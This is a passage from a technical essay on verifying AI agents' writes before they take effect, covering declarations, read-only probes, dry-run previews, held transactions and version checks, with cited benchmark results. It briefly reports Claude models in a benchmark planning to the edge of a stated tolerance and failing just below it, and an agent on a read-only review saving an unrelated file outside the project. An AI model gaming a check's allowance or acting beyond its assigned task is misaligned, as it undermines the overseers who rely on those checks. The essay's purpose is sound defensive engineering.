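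Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others. Proponents of the method criticized the experiment, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Interest in the method has since revived. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the cost of writing a program several times used to be a major obstacle, and that language models have greatly reduced it. But two runs of the same model share the same training, so they may well have more misconceptions in common than students at two universities.

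Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall studied self-checks, which are closer to a declaration, in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990). A self-check is a test inside a program that compares the program's state with what should be true at that point. They hired 24 graduate students, who each wrote checks from the specification alone, then added checks to an existing program after reading its code.

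The students differed greatly in how well they did this. Some checks were in the wrong place and missed errors they might have caught. Many others reported errors that did not exist, so the students had added new faults along with the checks. For an agent, these would be misses and false halts. Yet the checks also found faults that a comparison of 28 versions on a million cases had missed. The researchers explained that a self-check can examine the program's internal state, while the comparison looked only at final results.

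Combining checks written from the specification with checks written after reading the code was generally more effective than using the specification checks alone. This is consistent with the advice to hide the command from whoever writes the declaration if the command is used only to decide where to look. For Alder, the command's text shows that the accounts table needs a probe, and the closing list supplies the numbers the probe should find.

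### How well models predict the results of their actions

An agent-written declaration can also be wrong when the command is right, which causes a false halt. How often this happens depends on how well models predict the results of their actions.

The most direct measurement is in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team trained a model with about 35 billion parameters to predict how a computer system would respond to a given action. They tested it before and after this training on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. When the model explicitly predicted the response in its written reasoning, they compared the prediction with what happened. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

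In one task, the model had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The untrained version expected a new routing rule to solve the problem and kept trying until it ran out of time. The trained version predicted that the server would reject the recipient before consulting the rule, so it changed the list of recipients instead.

An accuracy of 78.3% would be too low if every wrong prediction halted a correct action. Over ten steps, with independent errors, the chance of avoiding a false halt would be 0.783¹⁰, or about 9%. The 78.3% figure is only a rough guide to the accuracy of declarations, because the model chose when to make a prediction, it was small by current standards, and the researchers accepted any prediction that agreed with the response in meaning. But a declaration that 214 rows will change has to be right about much less than a prediction of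 everything a terminal will print.

The Qwen Team also tested larger models on 2,170 recorded actions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phone apps. Another model compared each prediction with the real response and scored it from 0 to 100. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 56.6, and the larger of the team's two specially trained models averaged 58.7. These scores are grades, not percentages of correct predictions. The models did best on format and consistency and worst on facts, which matter most in a declaration.

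Even these grades were lenient on the point that matters most for Alder. The graders required an exact match only for content the model could work out, such as the result of a calculation. They accepted a plausible guess for anything already in the system, such as the contents of an existing file, because no model could know it. A client's number of accounts is this kind of fact. A model can't predict 214 from general knowledge, however capable it is. It has to look the number up, so where it looks matters more than how well it predicts.

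Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *DynaDrive-Bench*, a benchmark in which an agent plans a driver's day in a simulated city by deciding when to leave, where to park and when to refuel. Their method, SimAct, gives the agent a tool that simulates up to four candidate plans in a copy of the city. The copy contains only what the agent could know, such as typical traffic and accidents it has already seen. The tool reports each plan's delays, costs and remaining fuel, and recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day.

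Over 144 simulated days, SimAct raised the average score of eight models from 34.6 to 48.2 out of 100, and every model improved. The researchers then took the simulator away and had two of the models predict the results of their plans themselves:

| Model | No prediction step | Model predicts | Simulator predicts (SimAct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 34.0 | 44.3 |

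Self-prediction helped one model and harmed the other, while the simulator helped both. This supports taking the expectation from outside the model, but an outside source can be wrong too. Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the simulator's recommendation lowered its score from 50.7 to 40.6, because the model's own departure time was better than the forecast's. SimAct therefore uses the recommendation only as advice. A declaration has to be binding, so it needs a source more reliable than a traffic forecast, as a closing list usually is.

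### Using only confident predictions

If a model's predictions are sometimes good, a designer might use only those in which the model is confident. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, built this rule into a system called WorldEvolver. Before an agent acts in a text-based game, a model predicts what the game will reply. The system computes a confidence score from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens (words or parts of words) of its prediction:

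q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The agent sees the prediction only if q reaches a set threshold.

The filter raised the agents' success rate in all eight combinations of model, game and agent type, compared with showing every prediction. Compared with showing no predictions, the results were mixed. The weaker model, Gemma-4-26B, improved in all four of its combinations. The stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, improved in two and got worse in two, with differences small enough to be chance. In one game, poor predictions from an earlier method lowered GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 50% to 30.6%.

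Predictions were much more accurate when the model could draw on experience of the particular environment. Without it, Gemma-4-26B predicted the game's exact reply 3.6% of the time in a household game and 0.4% in a science game. WorldEvolver keeps a record of earlier actions and their results, and turns wrong predictions into written rules. With these, the figures rose to 52.9% and 51.6%. An agent that declares the expected effects of a database write would probably also benefit from a log of what earlier writes to the same database changed.

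The confidence rule would need two changes to suit a declaration. First, when WorldEvolver withholds a prediction, the agent acts anyway. Before a write, a missing expectation should instead send the agent to another source, or halt it if there is none. Second, the score averages over the whole text, which can hide doubt about the one number that matters. If the model gives 50 tokens of a 51-token declaration a probability of 99% and the token "214" only 20%, the score is still about 0.96. A designer would have to score the count and the account numbers separately. Xuan Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

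Asking the model how confident it is avoids that problem. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, asked models which of two machine-learning programs would perform better, without running either. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It was right more often when it stated higher confidence. It also did better with a verified report on the data than with the code alone (61.3% against 56.7% on a smaller set of pairs), which again suggests that good information helps. However, a confidence threshold does little against a misunderstanding, because an agent that is sure Alderbrook belongs to Alder will declare 231 accounts with high confidence.

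The variables a prediction uses can also matter. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested small trained predictors, not language models, in artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. Predictors that used the system's own variables, which Madapathi likens to database fields, led to fewer unsafe actions than those that had to learn their own. Even the best fell well short of a perfect predictor. The experiment was far removed from language-model agents, but its result is consistent with the advice to declare expected effects as fields and values rather than in prose.

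None of these experiments tested a check based on the agent's own declarations. The prediction studies never compared a declaration with a database before a write. In the main EffectMatch tests, the acting agent did not supply the approved changes. Zhang and colleagues derived them from hand-written task specifications and separate business calculations or, in the largest comparison, took them from the saved results of earlier correct runs. It is therefore unknown how many wrong commands, and how many correct ones, an agent's own declarations would stop.

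### Comparing the four sources

| Source of the declaration | Errors it can expose | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acting agent, copying from its command | Hidden effects | Any wrong selection or value in the command |
| Acting agent, working from the request | Slips and hidden effects | Its own misreading of the request |
| Second model, working from the request | Slips, hidden effects and some misreadings | Misreadings that both models share |
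| Rules in the application | Departures from the rules, including misreadings | Cases that the rules' author didn't foresee |
| Person | Misreadings by the agent | Mistakes in the person's own list or count |

A second model adds little if it sees only what the agent saw. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 38 pairs of planned actions to review. In each pair, one action was harmless and the other would have a hidden effect, but the information available beforehand was identical. The model allowed 8 pairs, refused 6 and referred 24 to someone else, so it held back 30 harmless actions along with 30 harmful ones. No reviewer could have done better with that information, because allowing a harmless action meant also allowing the harmful one paired with it. A second model is more useful if it has a separate source of facts. For Alder, it should get the closing list and the request, but not the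 agent's search or its results.

Rules in the application are the best source for operations that a company performs often. In the order cancellations that Zhang and colleagues tested, one rule worked out the permitted changes for many orders by selecting the items that had not shipped and calculating each refund from the order's data. A language model plays no part in applying such a rule, so the agent's misreading of a request can't affect it. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of operation, and a mistake in a rule affects every job that uses it. A rule also can't determine which client the employee meant.

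The expectation has to come from a person, who has often already supplied it. An employee who sends a list of accounts to close, for example, has already declared most of the expected change. Showing the employee a finished declaration and asking for approval is a much weaker check, because "231 accounts" looks as plausible as "214 accounts" to someone who hasn't counted. If there is no list, the program should ask the employee for the expected number before showing the agent's.

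Whoever supplies the expectation should also set the tolerance, and the agent may be better off not knowing it. In DynaDrive-Bench, the car had to return home with enough energy for the next day, but the instructions allowed a shortfall of up to 10% of the minimum reserve. Claude models planned for that limit and repeatedly ended just below it. When Hu and colleagues removed the allowance from the instructions without changing the scoring, Claude Sonnet 5.5's failures of this kind fell from an average of 6.3 to 2 in 60 days. An agent that knows a check will accept five extra rows might likewise stop trying to avoid them.

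Different fields of a declaration can come from different sources. For Alder, the account numbers come from the closing list, and the employee states the count separately in the request. Under an application rule, closing an account changes only its status, from "active" to "inactive". The agent only has to connect these to the right table and columns.

Some requests have no independent source for the expectation. If the employee asks the agent to "clean up the old accounts", there is no list, and perhaps no rule about what counts as old. Any number the agent declares would be its own guess at what the employee wants. The agent should first ask for a definition, such as no login for two years, which a separately written query can then turn into a list of accounts.

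## Probing the system before the write

Once the agent has declared the effects it expects, the checking program has to find out, without running the command, what it would change. In a database, the program can usually do this by keeping the command's condition and replacing the write with a read.

Suppose that this time the agent forgets the client filter, so its command would deactivate every active account in the table:

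```
command:  UPDATE accounts SET status = 'inactive'
          WHERE status = 'active'

probe:    SELECT count(*) FROM accounts
          WHERE status = 'active'
```

The probe returns 3,871 and the declaration has 214, so the program halts the write.

The program should copy the command's condition into the probe. If the agent wrote the probe itself, it might include the client filter in the probe after leaving it out of the command. The probe would then return 214, and the command would still deactivate 3,871 accounts. The copy must include everything that affects which rows the command selects, such as a limit or a link to another table. With a link, an account with three unpaid invoices can appear three times in a plain count, so the probe should count distinct account numbers.

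A full test of the Alder declaration takes several probes:

- Target. The program asks the connection that the write will use which server and database it reaches.
- Selection. The program fetches the account numbers that the command selects and compares them with the closing list in both directions. Here, 3,657 selected accounts are not on the list, and no listed account is missing.
- Starting state. The program looks up the 214 listed numbers and confirms that the accounts exist and are active.
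- New values. If a command calculates a value, such as a price increase of 5%, the probe does the same calculation in a read and returns the results.
- Triggers. The program lists the triggers on the table. The list reveals that the write would set off something else, though often not what that would change.

The starting-state probe can't replace the selection probe. It doesn't use the command's condition, so it would find 214 active accounts even if the command were missing its filter.

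### Why a row estimate is not a count

In many databases, the EXPLAIN command shows how the database plans to run another command, including how many rows it expects at each step, without running it. PerSQL's *Guard agent writes with propose*, a recipe from a database vendor, uses this estimate to guard an agent's writes. The service estimates how many rows a command will affect and issues a single-use token for running it. In the recipe's example, the program lets the token expire if the estimate is above one row.

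According to PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN*, the estimate comes from table statistics that the database calculates from a random sample, so it can change whenever the database takes a new sample. A rough figure is enough for the database to choose between reading the whole table and using an index. It would probably make the same choice for 214 rows as for 231, but in the Alder case that difference separates the right command from the wrong one. The PerSQL example is safer than most because it selects one task by its ID, so the command can't affect more than one row if IDs are unique.

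A program can also read the wrong number from the output. For an update, PostgreSQL shows zero rows on the first line and the estimate for the selected rows on a line below. A check that takes the first number and rejects anything above one would accept every update.

PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN ANALYZE reports actual row counts, but it does so by running the command, including any side effects. The documentation suggests rolling the command back afterwards, so this is a held write rather than a probe. Plain EXPLAIN only estimates the row count, and is better used to judge whether an exact count would be too slow to run on a busy system.

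### Files and cloud resources

Files need different probes. Suppose the agent also has to delete Alder's six exported reports and drafts this command:

```
rm -r exports/$CLIENT/*
```

The checking program starts in the directory where the command will run, fills in the variable and the asterisk as the shell would, and lists the full paths. If CLIENT is empty, the pattern matches every client's reports.

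Next, the program has to resolve symbolic links, which are entries that redirect to another path. If exports/alder is a link to a shared folder, this command deletes the shared files, because the shell follows the link when it expands the asterisk. The command "rm -r exports/alder" would remove only the link, so the probe has to treat links the same way as the command being checked.

The program counts the files and adds up their sizes. The total size can reveal a mismatch even when the count is right, since six files totaling 90 gigabytes are probably not reports. For a command that copies or moves a file, the program should also check whether the destination already exists, because many commands overwrite a file without an error.

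Cloud resource names often cause confusion. Kubernetes, which runs programs on groups of computers called clusters, requires an object's name to be unique only among objects of the same type within a namespace, a named section of a cluster. A test namespace and a live one can therefore each contain a database called "billing". A colleague may also have deleted an object and created another with the same name. The new object has a different unique identifier, so the probe should compare identifiers as well as names.

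Checking an object's dependents matters as much as checking its identity. Deleting a Kubernetes namespace also deletes the objects in it, so a declaration that counts one deletion could leave out hundreds more. Some objects also list finalizers, which name cleanup tasks that other programs carry out before the object disappears. Like a list of triggers, finalizers show that the deletion will have further effects, but not exactly what they are.

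| Field | Database | Files | Cloud resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Server and database | Machine and working directory | Account, cluster and environment |
| Identities | Selected account numbers | Full paths, with links resolved | Type, namespace, name and unique identifier |
| Count | Distinct rows | Files and their total size | Objects, including dependents |
| Old values | Current values in the rows | Current contents | Current configuration |
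| Possible hidden effects | Triggers and linked tables | Programs that watch the folder | Cleanup tasks |

### Built-in previews

Some infrastructure tools have a built-in preview, which saves writing a probe for every type of resource. The preview only lists the predicted changes, so the checking program still has to compare them with the agent's declaration. If the agent reads and approves the preview itself, it is again checking its own work.

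HashiCorp's Terraform changes cloud resources to match a configuration file. Its plan command reads the current state of the existing resources, compares it with the configuration and lists the changes that would make them match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, but it does not try the changes out. Values that the cloud provider assigns, such as a new server's address, stay unknown until Terraform makes the change, as an example in Mintlify's *execution plans* shows. The plan also covers only resources that Terraform manages, so it would omit a server that a colleague set up by hand on a network Terraform is about to delete.

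Two options make a Terraform plan less complete. One skips reading the real resources, so the plan misses changes made outside Terraform. The other limits the plan to selected resources and whatever they depend on. A checking program should reject plans made with either option.

The program should also save the plan it checks. When Terraform applies a saved plan, it makes only the changes listed there, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. Without the saved file, the apply command generates a new plan, which the program hasn't checked.

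Kubernetes has two kinds of dry run. The client-side version runs on the user's computer. According to *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019), it skips the server's validation and its admission controllers, programs that check or alter a request before the server stores the result. It still needs access to the cluster, as a user learned in a GitHub discussion after trying to check proposed changes without cluster credentials.

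Kubernetes's server-side dry run puts the request through every normal stage except storage and returns the object that the server would have stored. The kubectl diff command shows how that object differs from the current one. The dry run can't show what would happen after storage, which is when other components start copies of a requested program, so a program that crashes on launch would pass. Random names and assigned network addresses will probably differ in the real run, so an exact comparison has to ignore them.

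Admission controllers can have side effects. The quota controller, for example, adjusts the available quota according to the request, as Kubernetes' *KEP-576* describes. The server therefore rejects a dry run that would involve a controller with side effects. For controllers that a company adds itself, however, the server relies on their configuration to declare any side effects, so a wrong declaration could let a dry run change something.

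Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has an operation called what-if that predicts the effects of a deployment file. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* lists many limitations, some of which would cause false halts. What-if may report that a property will disappear when the deployment would set it to a default value. It also reports a change for every property that uses the "reference" function, because it compares the current value with an expression it can't evaluate.

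Other limitations would cause what-if to miss changes. It doesn't open linked templates, so the resources in them never appear. It stops expanding nested templates after 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, and labels the remaining resources "Ignore". It uses the same label for existing resources that the file doesn't mention and the deployment won't touch. A program that treats "Ignore" as "unchanged" could therefore approve changes that what-if never examined. What-if also occasionally skips an entire module, and versions of Azure's command-line tool before 2.75.0 displayed no message when this happened.

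| Preview | What it works out | What it leaves unsimulated |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | Differences between the configuration and the resources Terraform manages | Values assigned during the change, resources outside Terraform, errors that arise only when the provider makes the change |
| Kubernetes, client-side | The object as the user's computer would send it | The server's default values, validation and admission controllers |
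| Kubernetes, server-side | The object as the server would store it | Everything that reacts to the stored object, final generated values |
| Azure what-if | Differences between the file and the current resources | Linked templates, anything beyond its limits, expressions it can't evaluate |

If a preview is incomplete, part of the declaration remains untested, and the program should halt or test that part with a separate probe.

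### Keeping probes read-only

A probe with a harmless name can still change the system. "EXPLAIN ANALYZE UPDATE" looks like a query but runs the update. Tan and colleagues cite a report from a user of the coding tool aider who wanted a patch to review. The --show-diffs option modified the files, and adding --dry-run produced no patch. They also cite a report of an agent that was assigned a read-only code review but generated an unrelated image and saved it outside the project. The project's files were unchanged, so checking only those files would have missed the image.

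Permissions keep probes read-only more reliably than instructions or a filter on the command's text. Probes should run under a separate database account that can only read. The checking program should hold the write credentials and use them only after the probe results match the declaration. Tan and colleagues restrict tools in a similar way. In one of their examples, the only tool a reviewing agent can call reads source code.

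Dry runs make it harder to separate permission to preview a change from permission to make it. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that may preview a deletion may also carry it out. The two requests differ only in the "dryRun" parameter, which must be set to "All". A request that contains "dryRun" with no value is a real write. The checking program should therefore send dry-run requests itself, with the parameter fixed at "All". Azure's what-if also requires write permission by default, but with the ProviderNoRbac setting it requires only read permission.

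Even a genuine read can have side effects. Opening a message may mark it as read, and reading from some queues removes the item. Terraform normally locks its record of the resources while it makes a plan, so a colleague's change may have to wait.

Probes also use capacity. In one of PostgreSQL's examples, the database examines all 10,000 rows of a table to select 7,000 of them. On large Kubernetes clusters, listing every object of some types can noticeably increase memory use on the servers that control the cluster. Kubernetes can return only the objects' metadata instead, which is enough to confirm that they exist. Running probes on a copy of the database reduces the load on the original, but if the copy lags behind, the program tests the declaration against old data.

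### Inferring assumptions from the action

Some errors can be caught without a declaration. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, present a program that infers what must be true for a coding agent's action to work, then checks whether it is. For an action a in a state s, they define the set of false assumptions as

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

Here φ(a) is the set of assumptions behind action a, and ψ is the probe that tests each one. If H is not empty, the researchers call the action a hallucinated tool call.

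Suppose an agent is about to run a script that contains the line "from dvc import DVC". StateMirror reads the script and derives two assumptions, that a package called dvc exists and that it contains the name DVC. It checks both without running the script. The package exists but the name doesn't, so StateMirror reports a mismatch. If it can't determine an assumption from the text, or if a probe gives no clear answer, it lets the action pass.

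The researchers examined 4,398 recorded runs of a coding agent called SWE-agent and confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls were hallucinated. At least one hallucinated call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. About 43% of the errors concerned files and folders, 42% concerned Python packages and the names inside them, and nearly all the rest were misuses of the agent's own tools. The researchers traced 1,606 cases further. In 30.3% of these, the agent never retried the command and eventually failed the task.

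The recordings come from a collection published in 2024, so current agents probably make fewer of these errors. In the researchers' own live trial, StateMirror issued 50 warnings in 3,829 actions (1.3%), while 7.9% of the recorded calls were hallucinated.

The main test used 2,508 actions from four coding agents. Human annotators had classified 1,401 of them as hallucinated. StateMirror flagged 1,011 of these, and 64 of the other 1,107. Its precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was therefore 1,011/1,075 = 0.940. Its recall, the share of errors it caught, was 1,011/1,401 = 0.722. The researchers compared it with three language models acting as judges, and with a version that flagged every extracted assumption without testing any:

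| Method | Precision | Recall | Share of all actions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.819 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.616 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.608 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.574 |
| Assumptions flagged without probes | 0.579 | 0.979 | 0.591 |

The judges did only slightly better than a rule that labels every action as hallucinated, which would have been right 55.9% of the time. But they received only the action, some information about the project and a summary of earlier edits, while StateMirror could query the system. The comparison is good evidence for probing, but it doesn't show how well a model would judge if it could run the same queries.

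The precision figure also depends on the mix of actions, because more than half of those in the test were hallucinated. StateMirror wrongly flagged 5.8% of the valid ones. At that rate, if only 7.9% of actions were hallucinated, about half of its warnings would be false. The live trial had a much better result: immediate failures confirmed 46 of the 50 warnings. The valid actions in the test were probably harder than usual, since the researchers drew them from actions that showed signs of failure.

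StateMirror missed 390 hallucinated actions. The researchers attribute 288 of these misses (73.8%) to errors in extracting assumptions and 13 to the probes. For most of the missed actions, StateMirror extracted some assumption but not the false one. An assumption may be hidden in a command option or in an argument to a library function. For example, if a script passes the word "settings" to a library, the word could refer to a file, a folder or a database, and the script alone may not show which. Following the project's imports two levels deeper caught only 8 more errors and added 11 false alarms.

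Recall was lower, at 0.532, on 823 hallucinated calls from successful runs. Many of those errors depended on temporary files or on properties that exist only while a program runs.

A declaration could fill some of these gaps, because the agent may know that "settings" is meant to be a file. Inference would work well alongside it, because the program can derive some assumptions from the command even if the agent forgets to declare them.

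Preconditions, whether inferred or declared, don't stop an action that is possible but wrong. The Alder command without a client filter refers to a real table and real columns, so a version of StateMirror for databases would let it deactivate 3,871 accounts. Most of the actions that StateMirror stops would have failed with an error message anyway, so stopping them early prevents little damage. It does save work, and agents usually corrected a flagged action on the first attempt.

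### Quoted text as a built-in declaration

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested checks on shell commands and code edits. The shell command errors are much like StateMirror's. Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands for 482 installed tools and created 7,944 invalid ones, divided equally among nonexistent programs, malformed syntax, invalid long options and invalid short options. The checker had the shell parse each command without running it, looked up the program, and compared the options with the tool's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

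The syntax and program checks caused no false alarms. They caught half of the invalid commands, but Althoubi built the test so that exactly half had errors of those kinds. All 198 false alarms involved real options that the checker had failed to find in the help text. Ignoring options with a single dash and several letters lowered the false-alarm rate to 7.0%. This didn't reduce detection, but only because none of the artificial errors had that form. Althoubi recommends blocking commands with syntax errors or nonexistent programs, and only warning about unknown options.

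Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits written by a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so it is unknown how many real agent errors this would catch.

The tests on code edits are more relevant to silent failures. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and set the correct result of each in advance. The edits used different methods to identify the place to change. Althoubi then added or removed lines above that place, or altered the indentation, to imitate a file that had changed since the agent read it.

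| How the edit identifies the place | Correct | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers, after a one-line shift | 0% | 99.1% |
| Function name, in an unchanged file | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Exact quoted text, in changed files | 17.6% | 0% |
| Approximately matching text, in changed files | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The remaining edits failed without changing the file. The errors with function names occurred when a file had several functions with the same name. The 99.1% figure describes what happens after lines have shifted, when an edit by line number will almost inevitably hit the wrong ones. It doesn't measure how often files shift between an agent's reading and its edit.

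Quoting works because the quoted text is already a small declaration:

{the quoted text occurs exactly once}  replace  {the new text is in its place}

When an agent quotes the passage it wants to replace, it states that it expects this exact text to appear once in the file. The program can probe the file by searching for the text before it writes. If someone has changed the passage, the search finds nothing, and if the passage occurs twice, the search finds two matches. In both cases the program can refuse the edit. A line number alone doesn't allow this check, because line 40 usually still exists after other edits have moved the text.

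The protection depends on refusing uncertain matches. When Althoubi let the program take the first of several exact matches, 2.0% of the edits went to the wrong place. Approximate matching was much riskier when edits changed several places at once, and 39.3% of those edits were silently wrong. Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar to the quotation and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for ordinary approximate matching.

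A database command can use the same technique by repeating the old value in its condition:

```
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'inactive'
WHERE account_no IN (the 214 listed numbers)
  AND status = 'active'
```

If one listed account is now "suspended", it no longer matches, so the command would skip it and change only 213 rows, which the count would show. Similarly, one of Kubernetes' patch formats lets a change include a test of the current value, and the change fails if the test fails. These checks protect against outdated information but not against choosing the wrong object. For example, an agent that mistakenly targets an Alderbrook account will still deactivate it if it states the account's current status correctly.

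## Holding the write until its effects have been compared

Suppose the agent has corrected its command and every probe matches the declaration. The command selects the 214 listed accounts, and all of them are active. The write can still go wrong in two ways.

In the first case, someone logs in to a listed account from a new phone just after the probe. The login system changes the account's status from "active" to "verifying" until the user enters a code. The command changes only active accounts, so it skips this one and deactivates the other 213. In the second case, nobody logs in and the command deactivates all 214 accounts, but a trigger on the accounts table also adds 214 notices to the notifications table. A mailing program reads that table every ten minutes and will send 214 unintended emails. The trigger runs only when the accounts table changes, so the read-only probes did not produce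 any notices.

The database treats both runs as successful. An update that changes no rows is not an error, according to Crunchy Data's copy of the PostgreSQL manual. A held write addresses both problems because it lets the program compare the actual changes with the declaration before making them permanent.

### The gap between the check and the write

Security engineers call the first problem a time-of-check to time-of-use race, and MITRE's *CWE-367* lists it among common software weaknesses. Meyer illustrated the same timing problem with a shared queue. The most basic advice in GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* is not to check beforehand, because the check gives a false sense of security. That goes too far for an agent's probes, which also catch commands that were wrong from the start, but a probe shouldn't be the last check before a write.

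The gap can be much longer for agents than for ordinary software. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes an agent that reads some data, thinks for several turns and then proposes a change, by which time the data may have changed. For example, the agent might place an order based on a price it read five turns ago. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such races in language-model agents, and used 66 realistic tasks. Combining prompt rewriting, monitoring of the data for changes and tool fusion reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a later study found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

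The length of the gap between the check and the write matters. Zheng and colleagues, whose example of a stale data snapshot appeared earlier, tested 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a PostgreSQL database. In one experiment, a second process changed the data between the check and the write. The change made the write unsafe in 1,600 of 3,520 runs, and a check followed by a separate write prevented none of those unsafe writes.

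In another experiment, the changes came at random times. In one setting, with 16 processes changing data and agents pausing for 0.3 seconds after reading, 66% of unchecked writes were unsafe. A check immediately before the write reduced unsafe writes to at most 0.2% in every setting. A probe therefore removes most of the risk if the program runs it just before the write, but not if it relies on what the agent read earlier.

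### The write in SQL, step by step

A transaction is a group of database commands that takes effect as a whole or not at all. COMMIT makes its changes permanent and ROLLBACK discards them. Until the commit, other users of a PostgreSQL database can't see the changes. The Alder job could look like this:

```
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;

SELECT count(*) FROM notifications;      -- returns 9,120

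UPDATE accounts SET status = 'inactive'
WHERE account_no IN (the 214 listed numbers)
  AND status = 'active'
RETURNING account_no,
          old.status AS old_status,
          new.status AS new_status;      -- returns 214 rows

SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;

SELECT count(*) FROM notifications;      -- returns 9,334

ROLLBACK;
```

The program goes through these steps:

1. It opens a transaction and counts the notices.
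2. It runs the update. The RETURNING clause lists each changed account with its old and new status.
3. It compares the list with the declaration. Here, the count, the account numbers and both status values match.
4. It runs any triggers that would otherwise wait until the commit. SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE does this.
5. It counts the notices again and finds 214 more than before. The declaration said that the notifications table would stay the same, so this is a mismatch.
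6. It rolls back. If everything had matched, it would have committed.

The mailing program never sees the 214 notices, because it reads the table through its own connection and the notices disappear before any commit.

The program should use the returned list, not just the database's count of updated rows. That count includes rows that matched the condition but already had the new value, and it can leave out rows whose update a trigger suppressed. The list also shows each row with any changes made by the table's triggers, according to PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows*.

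However, the list includes only the rows the command itself changed. A trigger could also alter the billing table or other accounts, so a full check compares every row covered by the frame condition before and after the update, not just the counts.

The first line of the example prevents a false halt. By default, each query in a PostgreSQL transaction reads everything that other users have committed by then. If another program added a notice between the two counts, the new notice would look like an effect of the agent's command. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* explains that at the Repeatable Read level, a transaction reads the data as it stood at its first query, plus its own changes. Any difference between the two counts must then come from the agent's command or from something it set off.

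This setting also handles the login. If the status changed before the transaction's first query, the update returns 213 rows and the program rolls back. If it changed later, the database reports an error instead of updating the row, and the program has to roll back and start again. With the default setting, the database would wait for the login's change to finish, recheck the condition on the new version of the row, and skip that row. The program would again find 213 rows before committing.

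The checking program should decide quickly whether to commit, because the update locks the accounts it has changed and other programs have to wait to change them. If a person needs to look at a mismatch, the program should roll back first and run the command again later.

A rollback doesn't reset the counters PostgreSQL uses to number new rows, so the discarded notices may leave a gap in the numbering, which is usually harmless. A rollback also can't undo anything a trigger did outside the database, such as writing a file or contacting another company's server.

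### Version checks

A held write requires a database or service that can undo its changes, and it keeps data locked during the comparison. A version check is lighter. Each row has a version number that goes up whenever someone changes the row. The program notes the number when it reads the row, and makes the write depend on it:

```
UPDATE accounts SET status = 'inactive', version = version + 1
WHERE account_no = 50117
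  AND version = 17
```

If the account has changed since the program read it, its version is no longer 17 and the command does nothing. The command checks the version and writes the row in a single step, so the row can't change in between.

*Global Coherence* gives the general rule for several agents. If every proposal records the version of everything the agent read, and each commit checks that those versions are still current and writes in one step, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. For a language model, the hard part is recording everything it read, because a fact from many turns ago may have influenced the command.

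In the experiment where Zheng and colleagues made a change just before the write, version checks stopped every unsafe write in the main test but also blocked 80% of writes for which the change was harmless. A condition on the relevant facts, such as "the account is still active", stopped the same unsafe writes and blocked none of the harmless cases. But whoever writes the condition has to know which facts are relevant. When the researchers tried five more hazards that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent read it, the conditions missed all five. Version checks stopped three of these and missed the other two because the change was in a different table from the row they were checking.

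In one of those two cases, an agent deletes an unused stored file while another program adds a new reference to it. Making the delete command check for references prevented the deletion when the reference was already in place. But when the two operations overlapped, the file was deleted in all 100 trials, and the new reference pointed to nothing. Making both programs lock the file's row before doing anything else prevented all 100 unsafe deletions. This works only if every program that adds references also takes the lock first.

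The program should also record the version number itself. When it used the number in the agent's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used its own record. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the row's new version, so the write went through.

None of these checks would catch the 214 notices, because the checks test whether the data a write relies on is still current. The notices result from the write, so a program can find them only by looking at what the write changed.

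### How EffectMatch works

EffectMatch, the research program by Zhang and colleagues that supplied several earlier examples, is a more complete form of the held write. It compares the changes that the task owner or application accepts for a given run (the approved outcome, A) with the changes that the run made (the observed outcome, E). Both are multisets, so each repeated change counts separately.

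The comparison has three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Action before a commit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The record of changes is complete and E = A | Commit, if the final recheck also passes |
| Diverged | The record is complete and E ≠ A | Roll back |
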